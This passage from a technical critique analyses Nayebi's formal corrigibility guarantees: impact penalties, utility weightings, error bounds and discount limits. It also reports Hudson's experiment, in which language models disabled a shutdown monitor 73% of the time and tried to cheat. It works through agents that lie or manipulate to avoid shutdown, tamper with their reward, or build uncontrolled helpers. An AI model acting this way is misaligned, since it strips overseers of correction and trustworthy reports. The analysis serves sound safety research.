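The difference in the first row changes what the penalty detects. Suppose a vase stands on a shelf, and one auxiliary reward is 1 whenever it is there. If the agent moves the vase to a table, it can move it back, so AUP counts a loss of only a round or two of auxiliary reward out of 250. Under Nayebi's formula, the auxiliary reward drops from 1 to 0, the largest change possible. Suppose instead that the auxiliary reward is 1 when the vase is on the table, and the agent glues the vase to the shelf. AUP counts an almost total loss, because the goal is now out of reach. Nayebi's formula detects no change, because the vase wasn't going to be on the table one step later anyway. Nayebi describes U4 as a measure of reversibility,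 but under this definition it measures reversibility only if the auxiliaries themselves measure what remains possible.

One of the two auxiliaries defined in the 2026 version does this. It measures how likely the assistant is to enter a shutdown state within k steps if it stays idle and people and the rest of the environment do whatever makes shutdown most likely. Nayebi sets k to 1. Because the definition assumes the assistant stays idle, it avoids the fault that let AUP without a model disable its switch. The other auxiliary is 1 if the assistant's five utilities and their weights are unchanged, and 0 otherwise. The proof doesn't depend on choosing either of these auxiliaries.

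The 2026 version also switches to Turner's stepwise baseline, in which the environment and the human carry on while the assistant does nothing. The older baseline assumed that the world stayed frozen, so a battery that ran down by itself would have counted as the assistant's doing. Nayebi adds that the environment fixes the new baseline, so the assistant's policy can't shift it, and suggests that separate monitors could estimate it.

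Delayed effects remain a problem. Suppose the human approves an action that starts a timer, which will cut the off-switch's wire three rounds later. One step after the action, the switch still works, so the reachability auxiliary hasn't changed. The timer later goes off whether or not the assistant acts, so there is again no difference from the baseline. A larger k wouldn't help, because a switch that works on the next step also works within five. U2 also looks one step ahead.

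Armstrong's evasion works less well against auxiliaries that describe the world, because a vase ends up broken whether the assistant or a helper breaks it. But the two auxiliaries above describe only the assistant, and a dangerous helper could leave both unchanged. Nayebi deals with helpers separately, by making them inherit the five utilities.

### Impact ranked above the task

In AUP, an action can be useful enough to outweigh its side effects, but Nayebi's ranking rules this out. With the example weights from the previous section, U4 has a weight of 21 and the task a weight of 1, and the task payoff lies between −1 and 1. If an action completely changes one of ten auxiliaries, the penalty is 0.1, which lowers the score by 2.1 points. A better task outcome can add at most 2 points.

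The ratio of 21 to 1 works roughly like λ, which was 0.67 in the gridworlds. When λ exceeded 1 there, the model-free agent never reached the goal, because doing so ended the episode and with it the agent's ability to pursue any auxiliary goal. Random auxiliaries probably wouldn't work under Nayebi's ranking, since almost any useful action would change some of them. The designer has to choose auxiliaries that are affected by harmful work but not by useful work, which takes some knowledge of what people value. A contributor to *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, an online discussion, doubted that any impact measure could be useful without such knowledge, but thought it would be enough if designing one was easier than learning human values in general. That standard is reasonable, but strict ranking makes it harder to meet.

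The assistant always waits, so it can act on its aversion to impact only through its messages. Suppose it asks permission to drain a tank, and one of the ten auxiliaries records whether the tank is full. Draining is worth 1 and shutdown is worth 0. The assistant can truthfully report either that the pump passed its latest test, which leads the human to approve, or that the pump failed once last year, which leads the human to press OFF. Approval scores 34 + 22 − 2.1 + 1 = 54.9, and shutdown scores 34 + 22 = 56, so the assistant reports last year's failure. It would do so even if shutdown were worth −1, because shutdown would then score 55, which is still more than 54.9.

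This follows from Nayebi's definitions and conflicts with S3, which forbids the agent from causing the press. Nayebi argues that truthfulness removes the incentive to talk the human into pressing OFF for false reasons, but the assistant may still have true reasons to give. U4 can block misleading true statements, as Nayebi intends, if an auxiliary registers the outcome. But it also discourages a candid statement that leads to a useful action with the same impact.

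The two auxiliaries don't prevent this. Nayebi writes that the first penalises any change in the probability of an OFF press, but its definition takes the maximum over what others might do. It therefore records whether someone could press the switch, which a persuasive message doesn't change. The assistant's values also stay the same whichever reply it gets. If these were the only auxiliaries, the incentive would vanish, but only because U4 would no longer penalise draining the tank. A further auxiliary that recorded whether the assistant was on would penalise shutdown too. The assistant would then have a reason to talk people out of pressing OFF when the proposed action had no other impact, which violates S2. The designer would again have to balance the two branches, as in the 2015 model.

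The proof also assumes that the assistant can always find a truthful message with no impact. If the human approves everything, every message leads to an empty tank and a penalty of 0.1. The assistant still waits and tells the truth, because those steps of the proof hold even for the worst possible U4, but the theorem's claim that U4 is zero is false here. The assistant might not choose the smallest impact available, either. If one message leads to a penalty of 0.1 and another to 0.15, the difference is worth only 1.05 points, and a better result on the task can outweigh it. The third weight condition covers the gap between some impact and none, but not smaller gaps between two impacts.

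Nayebi offers two modifications for cases where the mildest penalty is very small. If that penalty were 0.001, U4 would need more than 2,000 times the task's weight. The first modification rounds every penalty up to a multiple of some step ε. With ε = 0.1, a penalty of 0.001 counts as 0.1, so U4 needs just over 20 times the task's weight. Rounding also keeps 0.1 and 0.15 distinct, since 0.1 stays the same and 0.15 becomes 0.2. But it treats 0.11 and 0.19 alike, so the assistant chooses between them based on the task. It also doesn't make the assistant more willing to accept a small side effect for a large benefit.

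The second modification subtracts a tolerance τ and penalises only the excess. This allows useful work, and it removes the incentive to seek shutdown when an approved action stays within the tolerance. But the tolerance applies to the average change, so with ten auxiliaries and τ = 0.1, an action can completely change any one of them without penalty, including the one that records whether the assistant's values are intact. The limit also isn't firm unless the designer rounds the excess or raises the weight, because a penalty of 0.101 before the subtraction would lower the score by only 0.021 points. And because the stepwise baseline resets each round, ten approved actions could change all ten auxiliaries without any penalty.

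## What the ranking secures over many steps, and what it does not

Nayebi motivates the five separate utilities with a negative result about agents that maximise the discounted sum of a single reward. Proposition 1 adds three things to such an agent's world:

- **Shutdown:** an action after which the reward is 0 forever.
- **Reward tampering:** an action, REWIRE, that replaces every later reward with a constant more than twice the largest genuine one.
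- **Catastrophic states:** situations that people consider terrible but that the reward function scores as positive.

Suppose genuine rewards never exceed 1 per round and the discount factor γ is 0.9, so honest work yields at most 10 in total. The agent won't choose shutdown if carrying on is worth more than 0. If REWIRE gives a reward of 3 per round, it is worth 30 in total, so the agent tampers. If the only way to a resource worth 1.5 per round leads through a catastrophic state, an agent with no better option goes through it. Nayebi concludes that no single reward can meet all five requirements in every world of this kind.

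The second step assumes an agent that values whatever signal it will receive later. An agent that instead judged the future by the number of paperclips would gain nothing from REWIRE.

Nayebi's agent also maximises a single number, the weighted sum of its five utilities, so Proposition 1 seems to apply to it. Nayebi replies that the gaps between the weights make the safety utilities dominate a bounded task reward. Theorem 1 shows that they do within one round, but this doesn't help against tampering. With the example weights (34, 23, 22, 21 and 1), the agent gets at most 57 per round, or 570 in total at γ = 0.9. A REWIRE constant of 115 per round would give it a total of at least 934, even if it got the worst possible score, −101, in the round when it tampered.

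The positive theorems do not cover this case because they include no tampering action. The same five formulas score every round, whatever the assistant does. Nayebi's ranking therefore addresses conflicts between safety and the task, but not an agent that can replace its own reward.

### Errors in the learned utilities

A real system would have to learn its utilities from data, and it would plan imperfectly. Theorem 2 allows for both in the one-round game. The model error ε_model is the largest gap, over all possible histories, between the learned total and the true one. The control error ε_ctrl is how far the assistant's policy falls short of the best policy, measured by the true total. The probability that the assistant fails to wait, lies or causes side effects is then at most

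(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)

The three Δs are the guaranteed gains from the proof of Theorem 1. With the example weights they are 1, 21 and 0.1, so the second factor is about 11, and the combined error must stay below 0.0009 to keep the failure probability under 1%. Most of the 11 comes from the smallest gain, which a designer can increase by changing the weights. Weights of 72, 42, 41, 40 and 1 reduce the factor to about 0.6, but larger weights also magnify any error in the individual utilities.

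The theorem also covers benefit to the human, if the human is vigilant and shutdown does no harm on average. If the example agent's safe behaviour is worth 0.5 on average, the agent remains beneficial overall as long as the combined error is at most 0.03.

The abstract describes utilities learned to a small mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem limits the maximum error. The difference matters a lot for an agent that searches for high scores. Suppose the learned total is exact except in one history out of a million, where it scores a lie 50 points too high. The mean-squared error is only 0.0025. But lying normally lowers the total by 44 points, so an agent that can bring about that one history gains 6 points by lying.

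In a January 2026 talk, Nayebi objected that a large enough task reward can outweigh any finite penalty, and repeated the 2015 warning that an agent will look for loopholes. Bounding the task reward answers the objection, but the warning still applies to any learned utility with a rare, large error that the agent can find.

### The limit on patience

In the multi-round game, the assistant proposes an action each round, and an OFF reply ends its activity for good. It maximises the discounted sum of its weighted totals. Theorem 3 uses the same replacement argument as before, but correcting one move can now change the score in every later round. To cover the worst case, the theorem requires each of the three margins to exceed

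ε₀ = 2B_max γ/(1 − γ)

where B_max is the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by its bound B. For the example agent, B_max is 101 and the smallest margin is 0.1, so the condition holds only if γ is below about 0.0005. Such an agent cares about almost nothing beyond the current round.

Other weights do only slightly better. The margin for U4 is |c_min|α₄ − 2Bα₅, which is always less than α₄. The weights α₂ and α₃ must both exceed α₄, and the first weight condition then puts α₁ above 1.5α₄. The weights therefore sum to more than 4.5α₄, and ε₀ is more than 9α₄γ/(1 − γ). For the margin to exceed ε₀, γ must be below 0.1, or below about 0.011 if the mildest penalty is 0.1, as in the example. By comparison, Turner's gridworld agents used a discount factor of 0.996.

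The appendix to Nayebi's longer version raises one weight at a time to get higher limits of 1/2 for each of the first two margins and, when every nonzero penalty is the maximum, 1/3 for the third. But α₄ has to stay below the three weights ranked above it, so raising it far enough means raising those too, and ε₀ rises with them. An earlier version of the paper suggested widening the gaps as γ approaches 1, which fails for the same reason.

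For higher discount factors, the appendix proposes reward clipping, which cuts off rewards beyond some bound. Clipping each round's total to between −K and K shrinks ε₀ to 2Kγ/(1 − γ), but then no two totals can differ by more than 2K, so no margin can exceed ε₀ once γ reaches 1/2. Clipping can also erase the penalties. With K = 10, waiting and telling the truth scores 10 instead of 56, and waiting and lying scores 10 instead of 12, so lying no longer lowers the score. Clipping only the task reward doesn't help either, because the limit of 0.1 comes from the safety weights.

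Even for an agent that meets the condition, the bound on failure weakens quickly with more rounds. Nayebi emphasises that the bound is linear in the error, but the error is multiplied by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² and so on, with one term per round. At γ = 0.05, five rounds give a factor of 168,421. Weights of 210, 102, 101, 100 and 1 satisfy the condition at this γ if every nonzero penalty is the maximum, and the five-round failure probability is then at most about 10,000 times the error. The bound weakens this much because the fifth round counts for only 1/160,000 as much as the first, so a policy can be very close to optimal overall and still misbehave badly in round five.

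If there are no errors, the theorem guarantees that the assistant waits, tells the truth and avoids side effects in every round, but only if the assistant values the next round at less than a tenth of the current one.

### Why a patient agent avoids shutdown

Theorem 3's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an agent with a higher γ than it allows might still behave well. But Nayebi's definitions imply that an agent will not behave well if its γ is high enough.

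U1 gives the example agent 34 points for each round in which it waits, and nothing once it has been shut down. At γ = 0.9, future waiting is worth up to 34 × 9 = 306 points. In the previous section, the assistant that wanted to drain a tank preferred shutdown (56 points) to approval (54.9 points). Over many rounds, approval also preserves up to 306 future points, so the assistant now reports whichever fact will win approval. With these weights, its preference can reverse once γ is above about 0.03.

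A lie loses the agent 44 points. Suppose the human has doubts about this round's action but would never press OFF later. If a lie lowers the chance of shutdown from 20% to 5%, it avoids an expected loss of 0.15 × 306 = 45.9 points. This is more than 44, so the agent lies. At Turner's γ of 0.996, lowering that chance by about half a percentage point would be enough.

The agent may also stop waiting. If the human is certain to press OFF this round, the agent loses at most 114 points by acting at once, counting the lost deference reward, the disabled switch, the side effects and the task, but it preserves 306 points. Theorem 1's first guarantee, deference, therefore fails in repeated play.

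No choice of weights prevents this for a very patient agent. A lie reduces the agent's reward by 2α₃, which is less than 2α₁, while future waiting adds α₁γ/(1 − γ), which is at least 2α₁ once γ reaches 2/3. In a long enough game, such an agent therefore gains by telling a lie that turns certain shutdown into certain survival, if the action has no side effects and makes no difference to the task. Soares and colleagues described the same incentive to avoid shutdown in 2015, but here it comes from the reward for deference.

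A designer could keep giving the waiting reward after an OFF reply, much as utility indifference compensates an agent for shutdown. At γ = 0.9, the agent would then have at most 18 points of future task reward at stake, which is less than it would lose by lying. More patient agents would need larger weight gaps, and the side-effect penalty could still make shutdown too attractive. This repair looks promising, but Nayebi's theorems don't include it.

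A true ranking, with no weights, is also possible. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider a robot that receives a bonus for following a shutdown instruction. The bonus has to outweigh everything the robot could gain by disobeying, so it must grow with the number of tasks. An infinite bonus would give every obedient option an infinite score, so the robot couldn't choose between them. They therefore use a lexicographic ordering that ranks obedience above the task.

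Benavoli and colleagues leave decisions over time for later work. Ranking long-run totals would make Nayebi's problem worse. If total deference ranks above total truthfulness, even the smallest reduction in the chance of shutdown justifies any number of lies.

### One-step tests and short-sighted agents

A commenter raised a similar worry about *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi's summary of the work on the discussion forum LessWrong. The commenter argued that an agent that maximises expected values in strict order would in practice consider only the first, unless it was certain how its actions would affect that value. Nayebi replied that U1 to U4 are "local one-step tests", so the best action under them doesn't depend on predictions about the future. In Nayebi's view, only the task has a long horizon, and since it ranks below the safety utilities,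 discounting puts no pressure on them.

The reply describes the individual utilities fairly, but the agent in Theorem 3 adds up their scores across rounds, and that sum creates the pressure. The reply would fit an agent that counts the safety scores for the current round only and the task reward for the whole future. For that agent, at γ = 0.9, the total task reward could be ten times as large as in one round, so U4 would need more than 200 times the task's weight instead of 20. On paper this design works, because no amount of future deference could make up for a lie today.

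The commenter accepted that the formalism achieves what they both want, but said the challenge is to build an actual AI that is short-sighted in this way about U1 to U4. Designers still have to train an AI to behave as the formalism specifies.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) explicitly makes the agent short-sighted by setting its discount factor to zero. Before each action takes effect, the agent receives a reward equal to the long-run value it would expect if it refused all changes to its goal, plus a small bonus if it actually accepts them. The agent can still choose actions with good long-run results, but it gains nothing by protecting its goal. Hudson also proves that, if agents have a rich enough choice of actions, any corrigible goal that gives them no reason to avoid interruption must be short-sighted and must reward actions rather than outcomes. This suggests that badly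 chosen weights do not fully explain Nayebi's difficulty with patient agents.

Some evidence suggests that instructions can produce the intended behaviour. Hudson gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the models learned that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time, but this fell to 1% when the prompt gave them the transformed goal. They still tried to cheat about 92% of the time, so the transformed goal reduced their resistance to shutdown without otherwise changing their behaviour.

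Hudson did not train language models on the transformed goal. Conitzer, like Thornley, warns that good behaviour learned in training may not carry over to new situations.

As far as published work shows, no one has trained Nayebi's own utilities. An earlier version of the paper called the framework "implementable" and proposed a signal for each utility. For U1, for example, it suggested the probability a language model assigns to a stop token. The 2026 version omits these proposals and leaves learning the utilities as a next step. The only published replies to the proofs seem to be forum comments. Hudson's August 2026 revision discusses several earlier corrigibility proposals but doesn't cite Nayebi's.

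### Benefit and control over many rounds

Theorem 3 makes two further claims, and both are weaker than they first appear. The first is that, over many rounds, the assistant benefits a vigilant human compared with immediate shutdown. This guarantee requires g, the lowest expected task utility in any safe history, to be at least B. But B is the highest utility possible, so every safe history would have to achieve the maximum expected utility. Even then, the permitted error would be zero, because it is proportional to g − B.

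The problem arises because the proof allows shutdown to be worth as much as B in every round. If the designer fixed the value of shutdown at 0, as in the original off-switch game, the same argument would need only a positive g and a small enough error.

The other claim is about gradual loss of control. Nayebi represents this with a meter that runs from 0 to 1 and rises with each action by an amount reflecting its risk, plus random noise. If the assistant commits no failure, the probability that the meter ever exceeds a level λ in T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/(2T)). This bound is weak for λ = 0.9, at 96% over 10 rounds and 99.6% over 100.

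The proof also assumes that no move raises the meter more, on average, than doing nothing would. Nayebi's definition of multi-step corrigibility requires this, but none of the five utilities refers to the meter. An assistant could wait, tell the truth, avoid every side effect that U4 measures, and still carry out ten approved actions that each raise the meter by 0.1. The assumption would also make the bound unnecessary, because a meter that starts at 0, can't go lower and never rises on average must stay at 0.

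### Successors and hacked agents

For S4, the requirement to build only corrigible successors, Nayebi adds an action called *spawn*, which creates a new agent, and stipulates in Theorem 3 that the new agent inherits the five utilities. This removes the option taken in the 2015 example, where an agent left out a stop function for a gain of 0.01, but it does not remove the motive. The action set may also include general commands such as *write*, and an agent that can write and run software may be able to build a helper without using *spawn*.

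Copying the values into a helper doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. A patient helper inherits the incentive to avoid its own shutdown. Each additional helper adds another chance of failure, and Theorem 3's bound covers only one assistant.

Hudson instead penalises the creation of incorrigible agents and lets the original agent refuse updates on its successors' behalf, so that it loses nothing by making them corrigible. This addresses the agent's motive to create incorrigible successors, but designers must list the actions that create such agents. Hudson leaves a full definition of those actions to later work and suggests that, for now, designers could list training neural networks on incorrigible goals.

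Attackers might also overwrite an agent's values. Proposition 4 states that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. To prove this, Nayebi imagines an agent that runs some program and violates corrigibility if the program stops. A perfect safety checker could then determine whether any given program eventually stops. This is the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. A corollary extends the result to current proposals for AI-assisted oversight, such as debate between AI systems. Neither result rules out proving that a particular, well-designed agent is safe.

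Proposition 5 offers a more limited check. The verifier runs many simulations of the agent, each for a fixed number of steps, and adds noise to the results to protect private data. Nayebi shows that the procedure is efficient and reveals only whether the agent passes. The proposition defines a safe agent as one with no chance of a violation within those steps, but the test in the appendix passes any agent whose estimated violation rate is below one quarter. An agent that violates corrigibility in 1% of runs would normally pass, but over 300 independent periods of the same length it would have a 95% chance of at least one violation.

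A stricter threshold would catch more of these agents but require more simulations. It wouldn't catch an agent that behaves well until just after the last simulated step. Nayebi recommends repeating the audits, which would limit how long such an agent could go undetected but might not prevent its first violation.
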